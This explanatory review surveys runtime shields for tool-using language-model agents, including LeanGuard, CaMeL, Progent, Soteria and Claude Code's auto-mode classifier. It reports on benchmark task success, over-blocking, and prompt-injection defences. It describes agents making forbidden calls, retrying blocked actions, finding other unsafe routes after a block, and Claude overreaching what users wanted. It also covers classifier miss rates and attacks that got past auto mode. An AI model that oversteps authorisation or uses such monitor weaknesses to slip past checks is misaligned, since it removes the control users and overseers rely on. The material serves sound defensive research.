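With bare denials, the performance gap is 3.8 percentage points, which chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.007). The gap shrinks to 1.8 points with explanations and is not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The shield may still reduce performance in that case, since under a normal approximation the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 4.6 points to a gain of 1. The difference between the two kinds of denial could also be due to chance (p = 0.13).

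With explanations, the effect ranged from a gain of 4.4 points for the 2B model to a loss of 6.5 points for the 27B model. The explanations probably didn't cause the 27B model's loss. It solved 43 tasks only with bare denials and 30 only with explanations, but in most of these tasks it received no denial under either condition. The outcomes differed because the simulated customer took the conversation in a different direction. Among the tasks where at least one run included a denial, the model solved 13 only with bare denials and 9 only with explanations.

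With explanations, the average combines a 7.9-point fall in retail success with gains of 2.4 points in the airline tasks and 2.5 in telecom. Sankar and colleagues also ran the 4B model four times on the benchmark's official test tasks, and retail success fell from 86.9% to 75.0%, so the retail loss is unlikely to be due to chance.

### What the shield blocked

Under the two shielded conditions, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls. Its intervention rate was 8.0% with bare denials and 6.3% with explanations.

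For 164 of those calls, the only rule broken was one of two that are stricter than the benchmark's own. The benchmark would have allowed these calls, so they are a direct count of over-blocking. Nearly all of them broke a rule that lets the agent modify each retail order only once, which could block a customer who changed the address from then changing an item. This rule may explain much of the retail loss, and rerunning those tasks without the rule would show how much.

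A fault in how the software handled prices stopped another 72 calls. The two causes together account for 14% of all blocks, so at least that share of blocks stopped harmless calls. If every call that LeanGuard allowed was harmless, the harmless-block rate from these causes is about 1%. The two figures differ so much because of the base-rate effect described at the start.

Many of the other blocks made little practical difference. In 534 cases, a telecom agent tried to use a tool it did not have, usually one on the customer's phone. Sankar and colleagues also replayed the unshielded runs through LeanGuard's rules. Fewer than 600 calls broke a rule, and only 33 of those had gone through and changed a record. The true number is higher because the replay could not check whether the customer had given approval. Missing approval was a common reason for blocks in the shielded runs, with 338 cases.

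Sankar and colleagues ran two other guards on the same tasks. Task success was 71.6% with ToolSafe, which uses a trained model to judge each call, and 66.9% with Progent, which restricts the agent's privileges. Neither significantly changed how often forbidden calls altered a record. LeanGuard let none through by design, because the test used LeanGuard's own rules.

### Repeating a denied call, or correcting it

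Agents often retry a denied action. When denials came without explanations, the 2B model made 271 blocked calls attempting 141 different actions. With explanations, it made 144 blocked calls attempting 104 different actions. Across all five models, explanations cut blocked calls from 983 to 719.

Explanations also helped agents recover denied actions, meaning that they met the missing requirement and then completed the action. Recovered actions rose from 34 to 48, or from 5.5% to 9.1% of all denied actions (p = 0.02). Some denied actions should stay blocked, such as cancelling a ticket when the airline's rules forbid it. But in hundreds of other cases, the agent only had to take an earlier step or ask for approval.

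About three quarters of runs with a recovered action ended in success, compared with about 35% of runs with a denial but no recovery. Recovery probably explains only part of this difference, because on easy tasks it is easier both to recover from a denial and to finish.

*The Verifier Tax* (2026) reports a similar weakness with checks on tool calls. The checks intercepted forbidden actions in up to 94% of runs, but agents often ran out of turns before revising their actions. A blocked customer-service agent usually has to work out what to do differently, whereas the robot arm in the earlier experiments could wait for a person to move and then carry on.

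### Searching for a permitted call

A shield could also propose the correction itself. Sankar and colleagues wrote a search that tries up to 32 edits to a denied call, in order of preference, and returns the first one it can prove the rules allow. This resembles action projection, except that the designer must list which edits would still give the customer what they wanted.

Only 252 of the denials came from wrong values in the call, the kind of error an edit can fix. The search found a permitted edit for 88 of them, in a median time of 2 milliseconds. Of these edits, 64 sent a refund to the original payment method, and 18 paid for a flight change by card instead of with a travel certificate.

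The search ran after the conversations had ended, so no agent received its suggestions. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the same correction itself. Of those 22 tasks, 16 succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. The suggestions therefore look useful, but an agent that finds the right correction may also be better at the rest of the task. Customers might still object to an edit the rules permit, such as a refund to a credit card when they asked for a gift card.

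### When the agent has no permission to write

LeanGuard appears to reduce agents' usefulness far more in a second test. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack, to study agents under attack. It also includes harmless tasks to measure how useful an agent remains.

Sankar and colleagues ran LeanGuard in seven of the platform's 14 areas. They gave the agent permission to read the customer's own records and public data, but not to write anything. The table shows success on benign tasks, averaged over the five models.

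| Area | No shield | Read-only shield |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% | 75.3% |
| Customer service | 71.1% | 29.0% |
| Travel | 66.6% | 0% |
| Finance | 86.7% | 0% |
| Medical | 45.9% | 0.3% |
| Computer files | 22.2% | 3.0% |
| Legal | 9.2% | 0% |
| All | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The telecom tasks rarely required a write, so blocking writes did not hurt the agent's performance. But an AI agent meant to book travel or make trades cannot do its job if those actions are blocked, however accurate the check is.

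The reasons for the failures support this explanation. Agents solved 1,918 harmless cases without the shield but failed them with it. In 94% of these cases, the shield first intervened by blocking a write that the agent had no permission to make. About half of the 1,918 were medical cases in which the agent could not even register the patient. In only 5% of the cases, the first intervention was to block a call that LeanGuard could not evaluate, such as a share purchase with no stated price.

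The 40.6-point drop therefore comes mostly from the limits on what the agent is permitted to do, not from the quality of the checking. A designer who sees such a drop should first ask what the agent needs to do. Letting it book after the customer confirms might recover much of the loss, while a more accurate rule check would recover little.

The same choice affects the security results, because an agent that cannot write is also hard to misuse. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. In telecom, it fell from 55.1% to 2.4% with no loss on harmless tasks, but a phone company whose agent had to change contracts might not get the same result.

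### How blocking can raise task success

Blocking a tool call sometimes prevents a task from failing. The airline tools in τ²-bench will cancel a reservation even if the rules forbid it, and they return no error. The agent then proceeds as if it has finished, but the record is wrong and the task has failed. If a check blocks the cancellation, the agent can still complete the task correctly.

*Reason Less, Verify More* tested this idea with four small programs, called gates, that compare a proposed write with the database. The agent used gpt-4o-mini, a small, inexpensive model, and attempted each of the 50 airline tasks five times with the gates and five times without. Task success rose from 29.6% without the gates to 42.0% with them, a gain of 12.4 points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks in all five attempts, up from 8%.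 In fifteen further attempts per task, success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%.

Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something. The success rate on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while the change in the other 24 tasks could be due to chance. In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation. Agents with the gates succeeded in all 16 attempts, compared with at most one success for agents without them, because the gate uses the booking record rather than the customer's claims.

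The gates differed greatly in accuracy. The study counted a block as a mistake if the benchmark's reference solution makes the same call.

| Gate | Blocks | Mistaken blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation must meet the airline's conditions | 161 | 0 |
| Agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 20 |
| Baggage changes must follow the allowance | 42 | 40 |
| Number of passengers must not change | 9 | 0 |

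About 20% of blocks were harmless across all four gates, but 95% were for the baggage gate. According to the study, almost all of the improvement came from the cancellation gate. But in a version with five gates, removing that gate lowered success by only 2 points, while removing any of the others raised it by 3 to 6 points. Differences this small may be noise, but they suggest that even a gate that makes no mistakes doesn't necessarily help with the task.

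The gates did not help where the tools already enforced the rules. On eight retail tasks, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, largely because a programming error made a gate block corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. On another tool-use benchmark, the one gate tested never blocked anything. Some agents also failed to recover after being blocked. In one airline task, the agent ran into the same gate repeatedly and failed all five attempts.

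This pattern fits LeanGuard's results, which were worst in retail and slightly positive for the airline. It may also explain why LeanGuard did not raise success overall. A block can save a task only if the forbidden call would otherwise have gone through and made the task fail. Such violations appeared in just 2% of the unshielded Qwen runs, although the replay could not detect missing approvals. The gates blocked at least one call in a third of the gpt-4o-mini runs.

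Some of the gain may come from the explanation the agent received with each rejected call, rather than from the blocking itself. The researchers wrote and tested the gates on the same tasks, so a trial on new tasks would be more convincing than further repetitions.

### Stronger models

A model that rarely breaks the rules has less to gain from a shield but can still be harmed by the shield's mistakes. *Reason Less, Verify More* repeated the airline test with the much stronger gpt-5.2. Success rose from 61.2% without gates to 71.6% with them, but the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points and there was no replication. Three tasks got worse after gates blocked calls, which suggests gates chosen for one model can be too strict for another.

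Newer models still make forbidden calls. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 made them in about 15% of the test cases that invited a violation, even though the rules were in its prompt. A shield can therefore still block violations, but whether it raises task success depends on how well it separates forbidden calls from legitimate ones.

*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) compares two kinds of check on the airline tasks, using three strong models. ToolGuard, an earlier system, uses generated code that has no access to the conversation. The paper's own checker is a language model that reads the conversation and the rules before each write, then blocks or allows the call. The table shows average success over four attempts per task.

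| Agent | No shield | ToolGuard | Checker that reads the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64.0% | 57.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5% | 58.5% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.0% | 51.0% | 69.5% |

ToolGuard lowered success for every model, and by 23 points for the best one. It blocked between 71% and 79% of attempted writes, compared with 37% to 58% for the other checker. In about half of the tasks the agent should refuse the customer's request, so many of these blocks were correct. But on the tasks that required a write, the share that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all four attempts fell from 50% to 19% with ToolGuard.

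Kang and colleagues trace the problem to missing information. A booking call looks the same whether or not the customer has said yes, so a check based only on the call must get one of the two cases wrong. They estimate that two thirds of the airline's requirements depend on the conversation or an earlier lookup. When they ran a simpler version of their checker without access to the conversation, it let no writes through in the 104 runs that needed one. LeanGuard addresses this by keeping a separate record of confirmations.

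Here too, the wording of the denial affected how many turns a conversation took. ToolGuard's fixed error messages led agents to retry blindly, which added four to six turns to a conversation that needed a write. Denials from the checker that reads the conversation included the missing step, and that checker added two to four turns. But it is a language model and can misjudge a tool call, so it offers no proof like LeanGuard's.

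In *Soteria*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) present a system that writes a plan for the task and checks it against formal rules before the agent makes any call. A monitor then blocks forbidden calls, and the agent can consult the plan for an alternative. The next table shows task completion for Claude Opus 4.6, including runs that broke a rule. AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts are rule monitors without a plan.

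| System | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 64.0% | 53.5% |
| AgentSpec | 62.0% | 44.7% |
| Agent Behavioral Contracts | 56.0% | 35.1% |
| Soteria | 88.0% | 90.4% |

The monitors alone reduced completion, while the monitor with a plan raised it and left no violations of the formal rules. He et al. also separated the effects of the monitor and the plan in the airline tasks, using two smaller models. Adding the monitor to an agent that already had a plan raised completion from 54% to 60% for one model and left it at 62% for the other. Blocking an agent's actions seems to do little harm to completion when the agent has a plan.

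The size of Soteria's advantage is less certain. The unshielded Opus 4.6 completed 53.5% of the retail tasks, whereas the far smaller Qwen3.5-9B completed 83.3% in Sankar and colleagues' experiment. The set-ups differ. He and colleagues used a low reasoning setting and used each model to simulate its own customer, so their baseline may understate what Opus 4.6 can do. They also corrected and added rules while reviewing the results, so the rules may fit these tasks unusually well.

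Soteria's planning also raised the average cost of an airline task with Opus 4.6 from $0.32 without a shield to $0.80. In five runs with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and fewer attempts at each plan, Soteria completed 50.8% of airline tasks without a violation, and AgentSpec completed 48.0%. This difference could be due to chance.

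## Agent security rules tested on harmless tasks

A language-model agent reads emails, web pages and files as plain text and cannot reliably tell information from instructions. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in that text to make the agent carry out the attacker's task instead of, or as well as, the user's.

A shield against these attacks can also stop the agent from doing what the user asked. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark that can measure this loss. It has 97 ordinary tasks: 40 with email, calendars and files, 21 on Slack, 20 in travel booking and 16 in banking. Researchers can run each task with or without an attack, and there are 629 combinations of task and attack. A program inspects the agent's answer and the final state of the simulated accounts. The runs without attacks give the benign task success, and the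 performance gap is the difference in that success with and without a shield.

### CaMeL: plan first, read later

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others proposed in 2025, divides the agent's work between two language models. As Garby, Gordon and Sands explain in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), it keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do:

1. The first model sees the user's request but no outside text. It writes a program containing the tool calls for the task.
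2. When the program needs something from an email or web page, a second model extracts it. This model can return values but cannot call tools.
3. The software that runs the program labels each value with its source.
4. Before a sensitive call, the software checks the labels. It may refuse, for example, to make a payment to an account number that came from an untrusted file.

The first model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing that output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL needed a description of each tool's output format to reach reasonable task success. Developers can add these descriptions once, in advance.

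Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compare CaMeL with other defences for agents based on GPT-4o. They could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so its row shows the published figures.

| Defence | Benign task success | Task success under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |
| Detector that stops the run | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
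| Model that removes suspicious text | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |

CaMeL's success rate on harmless tasks is about 29 percentage points lower than the undefended agent's, though the two figures come from separate experiments. The gap disappears under attack because attacks divert the undefended agent from the user's task. On these figures, CaMeL would complete more tasks than the undefended agent only if at least 87% of tasks came with an attack. Its main benefit is preventing the attacker's actions, which task success doesn't measure.

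The model that removes suspicious text reduces performance on harmless tasks much less, but it relies on a language model detecting the attack, whereas CaMeL's restrictions apply even when no model detects one.

### The tasks CaMeL rules out

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks. With the label checks on, it completed 18 of 48 runs (37.5%) with each of the two models they tried. Turning the checks off roughly doubled its success rate.

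Some tasks require what the checks forbid. In one banking task, the agent must pay a bill saved as a file, so the payment details have to come from untrusted text. In a Slack task, it must invite someone whose email address is on her website. A person would consider both requests ordinary, but a rule based only on where data came from can't distinguish them from an attack.

The Slack results suggest that these checks, rather than the split between two models, cause much of the loss. TypeGuard has similar rules but lets planning and reading alternate. It completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without its rules and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

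Planning in advance also causes problems when the agent has to read something before it can know what to do. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) classifies AgentDojo's tasks by whether the plan depends on data the agent reads during the task. The plan depends on such data in 10 of the 21 Slack tasks, but in only 2 of the 40 tasks with email, calendars and files. Requiring a plan in advance might therefore hinder an office assistant much less than an agent that acts on messages from colleagues.

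Planning in advance also provides most of the security in the banking tests. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool call that the plan would never contain. With one model, CaMeL without its label checks still resisted 138 of 141 attacks in the remaining combinations. The label checks stopped the other three but halved task success. They may still be worthwhile where a single wrong payment is very expensive.

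Garby and colleagues' own agent allows exceptions. Its plan can mark a particular piece of outside data as trustworthy before the agent reads it. The agent completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with the checks on, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Without the exceptions, it completed noticeably fewer tasks.

### Progent: only the tools the task needs

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, leave the agent's design alone and limit its tool calls with a rule set written for each task. In their example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

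1. A language model reads the request and writes rules that allow only a search for that email.
2. The email turns out to ask for a summary of recent messages, posted on Slack. The model proposes a wider rule set that allows the agent to read email and post to Slack.
3. A solver, a program that answers logical questions exactly, compares the old and new rule sets. Progent applies stricter rules automatically, but wider ones need approval.
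4. The shield checks every call against the current rules and blocks anything they do not allow. It tells the agent why and asks it to continue the task another way.

Only 6% of the updates in the AgentDojo tests needed approval. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule writer, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues report that the success rate on harmless tasks stayed about the same. With other models as the agent, that rate fell only slightly, if at all.

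In these tests, Progent automatically approved every wider rule set. Shi and colleagues call this the worst case, which is true for security, but it is close to the best case for task success because the shield never denies a permission the agent turns out to need. If Progent denied every request for wider rules, the agent could not complete Alice's to-do list, since it learns which tools it needs only by reading the email.

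Losses were larger in other tests. Progent lowered task success by about 6 percentage points in Sankar and colleagues' customer-service experiment. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) measured 93.7% utility for Progent on one set of tests but 69.2% on another, and attributes the drop to Progent's reliance on lists of allowed actions.

*SecureClaw* (2026) ran adapted versions of Progent and CaMeL on AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks. Progent completed 59 (60.8%) and CaMeL 29 (29.9%). CaMeL's result is far below its published 53.6%, so its completion rate evidently depends a lot on the set-up. Progent's protection was slightly weaker, since 24 of 629 attacks succeeded against it and none against CaMeL.

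CaMeL is also slower. *Agent-Sentry* measured 26.6 seconds per run for CaMeL and 4.3 for Progent. *AttriGuard* (2026), which timed runs under attack, measured 165 seconds for CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 105 with Llama 3.3 70B, at least ten times as long as an undefended agent. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and others), which introduced CaMeL, reports that the median task used 2.82 times the usual input tokens and 2.73 times the usual output tokens. For Progent, *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) measured 5.7 to 11.9 seconds per harmless task, depending on the type of task.

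### Replaying recorded runs

Rerunning an agent for every new rule is slow and expensive. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) instead applied formal rules to AgentDojo's published recordings of an undefended GPT-4o agent. Each of their five general rules requires approval before one kind of risky action: deleting something, turning off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or setting.

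At least one rule fired in 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and in 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). If 2% of runs contained a successful attack, these rates would produce about 20 false alarms for every true one. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing runs for human review but not for blocking.

| Type of task | Fired on successful attacks | Fired on harmless runs |
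|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Email, calendar and files | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

The false alarms occur mainly because the user in AgentDojo sends one message at the start and never replies, so the agent has no chance to get approval for an action it proposes. The rules therefore fired on almost any action of a risky type, including payments the user had asked for. In 52.5% of recorded conversations from τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench, the customer gave explicit permission before the agent changed a record, so the same rules could have detected approvals there.

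Mistakes in classifying tools explain little of the false-alarm problem. The software classified tools by words in their names, and its labels matched hand-made ones for 47 of 54 tools. Using the hand-made labels instead raised the share of harmless runs with an alarm to 43.9%, because the software then recognised more of the risky actions that legitimate tasks also need.

A more specific rule fired on a payment only if the recipient had never appeared in the account records. In the banking tasks, it reduced false alarms from 44.0% of harmless runs under the general payment rule to 24.0%, but it also reduced detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, but recordings from other models also show fewer false alarms. In 700 harmless banking runs, the specific rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

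A similar rule for emails to unknown recipients lowered false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9%. Applying both rules across all four types of task had a smaller effect, lowering false alarms from 29.0% to 24.2% of harmless runs, because many of these runs also set off another rule.

### The lowest possible rate of false blocks

The payment rule improved because it used more information, namely the account's history. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives the general limit for a single decision:

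lowest false-block rate = roc_I(β)

Here I is the information available to the shield, and β is the share of violations it may miss. The function roc_I is the smallest share of harmless actions that any rule using this information must block. Combining rules or adding another model cannot reduce that share further unless it adds new information.

In the banking results, the specific payment rule reduced false alarms by more than its lower detection rate explains. If about one in nine of the general rule's alarms were dropped at random, its detection rate would fall to 70%, the same as the specific rule's, but it would still fire on 39% of harmless runs. The specific rule fired on 24%, so using the account's history removed a further 15 points of false alarms.

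Ray also tested how many harmless requests language models block when they act as judges and must guarantee a limit on missed violations. The 23 models had to distinguish AgentDojo's 97 user requests from 35 attacker goals. With missed violations limited to 10%, one of the models, Gemma-2-9B, blocked 78% of the harmless requests. With a limit of 5%, every model blocked everything.

The second result reflects the amount of data more than the quality of the judges. Ray's method needs at least 19 examples of violations to guarantee a 5% limit without blocking everything, and each half of the data contained only 17 or 18. A designer with few examples of attacks may therefore have to accept a very restrictive shield or a weaker guarantee, even with a good judge.

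### What a replay cannot show

In the replay study, a shield would have interrupted 29.3% of harmless runs at least once. Some of those runs might still have succeeded, because a blocked agent could ask for permission or find another way to finish, though it might also give up. Agents under LeanGuard seldom recovered after a block, and an agent that can't ask the user questions might do worse.

Ray proves that better analysis of the recordings cannot solve this. Two agents can have recordings that look identical without a shield, and their shields can make the same errors. After a block, though, one agent may stop safely while the other proposes a new violation, which the shield must also block. The shield then hinders the two agents to different degrees, and the difference can only be measured by running them with the shield on.

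Ray tested a small agent on 949 AgentDojo cases, all of which included attacks. Two language models of different sizes served as the shield.

| Shield | Calls blocked | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25.4% | 4.7% |
| 7-billion-parameter model | 12% | 24.3% | 3.2% |
| 3-billion-parameter model | 78% | 18.0% | 0.4% |

The stricter shield blocked more than three quarters of calls, but the agent completed about 70% as many tasks as before. Someone reading the logs would probably have expected a much larger loss. But the agent was weak to begin with, and a stronger one would have more successes to lose.

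Agents can also do worse in live tests than one would expect from the number of blocked actions. In the *Verifier Tax* experiment, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* attributes this to agents finding other unsafe routes after a block.

### When the data changes before the agent acts

Shields block some harmless actions for reasons unrelated to attacks. An agent may read a record, spend a few seconds deciding what to do, and then act on information that is out of date. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares shields that check for outdated information just before the agent's change takes effect.

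The tests used 16 operations involved in running computer systems, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting someone access. In one example, an agent tries to put a validated copy of a dataset into use. The table shows how three guards respond to changes made while the agent is deciding.

| Change | Guard against any change | Guard against a changed record | Guard that rechecks the conditions |
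|---|---|---|---|
| The copy fails validation | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Someone updates an audit field in its record | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Someone writes an unrelated note elsewhere | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

Zheng and colleagues count a blocked action as harmless if it would have completed safely without the guard. They tested the guards in a simulator on 3,456 proposals from three small language models. They also tested them in PostgreSQL, a widely used database, on scripted proposals that were always correct for the data the agent had seen.

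| Guard | Harmless changes that led to a block, PostgreSQL | Safe completion, PostgreSQL | Safe completion, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 54.5% | 56.2% |
| Any change | 100% | 29.0% | 34.1% |
| Changed record | 80% | 38.1% | 41.7% |
| Rechecks conditions | 0% | 74.4% | 73.3% |

In the simulator, the first guard blocked harmless actions in 39.2% of all decisions, the second did so in 31.5%, and the third never did. All three guards prevented every unsafe change in these tests. Without a guard, 45.5% of writes in PostgreSQL were unsafe.

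The guard that rechecks conditions has a negative performance gap, partly because of the scoring. The study counted a task as safely completed if another process had already produced the right result, even when the guard blocked the agent.

How often a crude guard blocks actions needlessly also depends on how busy the system is and what other users are doing. In a test with 16 processes changing data at the same time, Zheng and colleagues kept the guard the same but raised the harmless share of those changes from 10% to 70%. Needless blocks by the guard, which stops an action when a record has changed, rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempts.

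Rechecking the conditions is more precise because it ignores changes that don't affect whether the action is safe. But the designer has to list every condition that matters. Zheng and colleagues tested five dangers missing from the list, such as another job starting to use a file just before the agent deletes it. The guard that rechecks conditions let all five through, while the two cruder guards stopped three of them. A designer who isn't sure the list is complete may have reason to accept a cruder guard that blocks some harmless actions.

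The guard against changed records also has to get the record's version number from the software that served the data. When it used the number the language model supplied, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe changes, mostly because one model often copied the number wrongly. The checks took negligible computing time, with a median of 0.10 milliseconds to check for a changed record and 0.19 milliseconds to check the conditions.

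The message agents received after a block affected whether they retried. In cases where no retry was safe, they retried 48.2% of the time when they learned only that the version had changed and received a possibly outdated copy of the data. With current data, they retried 26.6% of the time. The rate fell to 5.2% when they also learned that a required condition no longer held, and to 1.6% when the message named the condition.

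## Claude Code's auto mode: a blocking check used in production

Most of the evidence on shields for language-model agents comes from simulated shops, banks and inboxes, but programmers use auto mode every day on real projects. Auto mode is a shield in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits a project's files and runs shell commands that can install software, delete files or change a company's servers.

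Claude Code originally asked the user for permission before it edited a file or ran a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that a user who has to keep answering these requests can't start a large task and walk away. People also stop reading the requests, and by March 2026 users were accepting 93% of them. Users could avoid the requests by running the agent in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer but needs new settings for each new capability. They could also turn all the checks off. In auto mode, a second language model, called the classifier, approves or blocks actions for the user.

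### How auto mode decides

The design in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, works roughly as follows:

1. Claude Code applies any rules that the user or their company has written to allow or forbid particular actions. It ignores permissions so broad that they would let the agent run any code.
2. Actions that only read data go ahead without a check. So do edits to files in the project folder, because programmers can review and undo them with version control software.
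3. The classifier checks everything else, including most shell commands. Its first check is fast and produces only a yes or a no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the first check flags the action, a slower second check looks at the same material and reasons about it before deciding.
5. If the second check also flags the action, Claude Code blocks it and tells the agent to look for a safer route without trying to get around the block.

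After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March, runs with no user present ended at that point. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now keeps working in such runs, but the blocked action stays blocked.

The classifier's rules cover actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the company, weakening security and skipping reviews. It also checks actions against the user's request and treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the project's code). If the agent starts deleting branches on a shared server, auto mode should block it, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

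### Hard enforcement, fallible judgement

Auto mode is a hard shield in the sense that the surrounding program enforces each block and the agent can't override it. The agent also can't persuade the classifier to allow an action, because the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations. It doesn't receive tool outputs, so an attacker can't influence it directly by planting text in a file. If Anthropic's server runs the check but returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

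But the decision to block comes from a language model that can wrongly block or wrongly allow an action, and nobody has proved a limit on its errors. LeanGuard, the customer-service shield, at least guarantees that every call it allows satisfies its formal rules. A Claude Code user who wants that certainty has to write a fixed rule. If the user only tells the agent not to upload code, the classifier will treat this as a reason to block uploads. But the classifier finds the instruction by rereading the conversation, and Claude Code may drop that message when it shortens a long conversation.

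### What the second check changes

Anthropic tested the classifier on tool calls by its employees, on real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

| Check | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
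| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If nearly all of the 10,000 calls were harmless, the first check would have blocked about 850 of them, and the second would have allowed all but about 40 of those. The slower second check runs only on flagged actions, so it delays roughly one harmless action in twelve. The tradeoff is that the classifier misses more dangerous actions. The 17% figure is imprecise because it represents only about nine cases.

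Anthropic measured its own product on traffic from its own staff. It doesn't explain how it decided which calls were harmless, or say whether the 10,000 calls include the reads and edits that skip the classifier. If they do, the classifier blocks more than 0.4% of the harmless actions it checks.

The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and now uses Sonnet 5 by default, with more rules. Anthropic also made it stricter after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that got past it. The share of Apollo's artificial attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports this result but doesn't update the share of harmless actions blocked, so it is unclear whether the stricter classifier also blocks more of those.

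### From one action to a whole session

A rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but a coding agent may run hundreds of commands in a session. If f is the harmless-block rate, n is the number of harmless actions that the classifier checks, and its errors are independent, then

chance of at least one harmless block = 1 − (1 − f)^n

At a rate of 0.4%, a session of 200 actions has about a 55% chance (1 − 0.996^200) of having at least one harmless action blocked. The chance is 18% for 50 actions and 87% for 500. A session of 200 actions would have 0.8 harmless actions blocked on average. With the first check alone it would have 17, which would make the agent very hard to use.

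The classifier's errors are probably not independent, though. By default, it trusts only the project folder and the online copies of the project already linked to it. If a company keeps its data on a storage service that the classifier doesn't recognise, auto mode may block every upload there. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, an administrator can list trusted services so that the classifier "stops blocking routine internal operations". An agent may also retry a blocked action in a slightly different form, which the classifier is likely to block for the same reason.

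The limit of three blocks in a row gives another reason to doubt that the errors are independent. If each harmless action had an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, three in a row would be blocked in only about one in 80,000 sessions of 200 actions. But Anthropic tells users in its documentation that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about their systems. If so, most repeated blocks are mistakes with a common cause.

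If blocks of harmless actions clustered, fewer sessions would have any, but those sessions would have more of them. Suppose the overall rate stayed at 0.4% but these mistakes always came four in a row. About 18% of 200-action sessions would then have at least one, instead of 55%, but all of those sessions would reach the limit of three blocks in a row. A user who had left the agent to work alone might come back to find it waiting for approval.

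At the payroll company Gusto, an auto mode customer, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one block, whether correct or mistaken. At Anthropic's error rate of 0.4%, mistaken blocks of harmless actions would alone produce that figure if errors were independent and sessions averaged only 26 checked actions. Gusto's sessions may be that short, its mistakes may cluster, or its rate of mistaken blocks may be lower than Anthropic's.

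Anthropic says that when auto mode blocks a harmless action, the agent has to retry once and usually finds another way. Anthropic gives no figures on how often the agent succeeds or how long it takes. In most sessions the agent now learns only which rule it broke, although fuller explanations helped customer-service agents recover.

### A stress test with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), by Ji, Li and colleagues in Hong Kong and Zurich, tested auto mode on requests where it is hard to tell which actions the user has authorised. The researchers wrote 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs on shared computers, restart faulty services or remove stored files. One asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system with other jobs that have very similar names and that the agent must leave alone.

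The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many items they covered, and whether they concerned a low-impact or high-impact system. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted each request once, using simulated tools in an isolated environment. It tried to change something 253 times, and 111 of those actions were harmless. Auto mode blocked 22 of the 111 harmless actions (19.8%), and it missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked.

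In the stress test, the check blocked harmless actions at about fifty times the rate Anthropic measured. The stress-test rate varies a lot depending on which actions one counts.

| Harmless actions | Blocked | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 22 of 111 | 19.8% |
| Those that the classifier checked | 22 of 69 | 31.9% |
| On low-impact systems | 6 of 65 | 9.2% |
| On high-impact systems | 16 of 46 | 34.8% |
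| Service restarts | 13 of 40 | 32.5% |
| All except service restarts | 9 of 71 | 12.7% |

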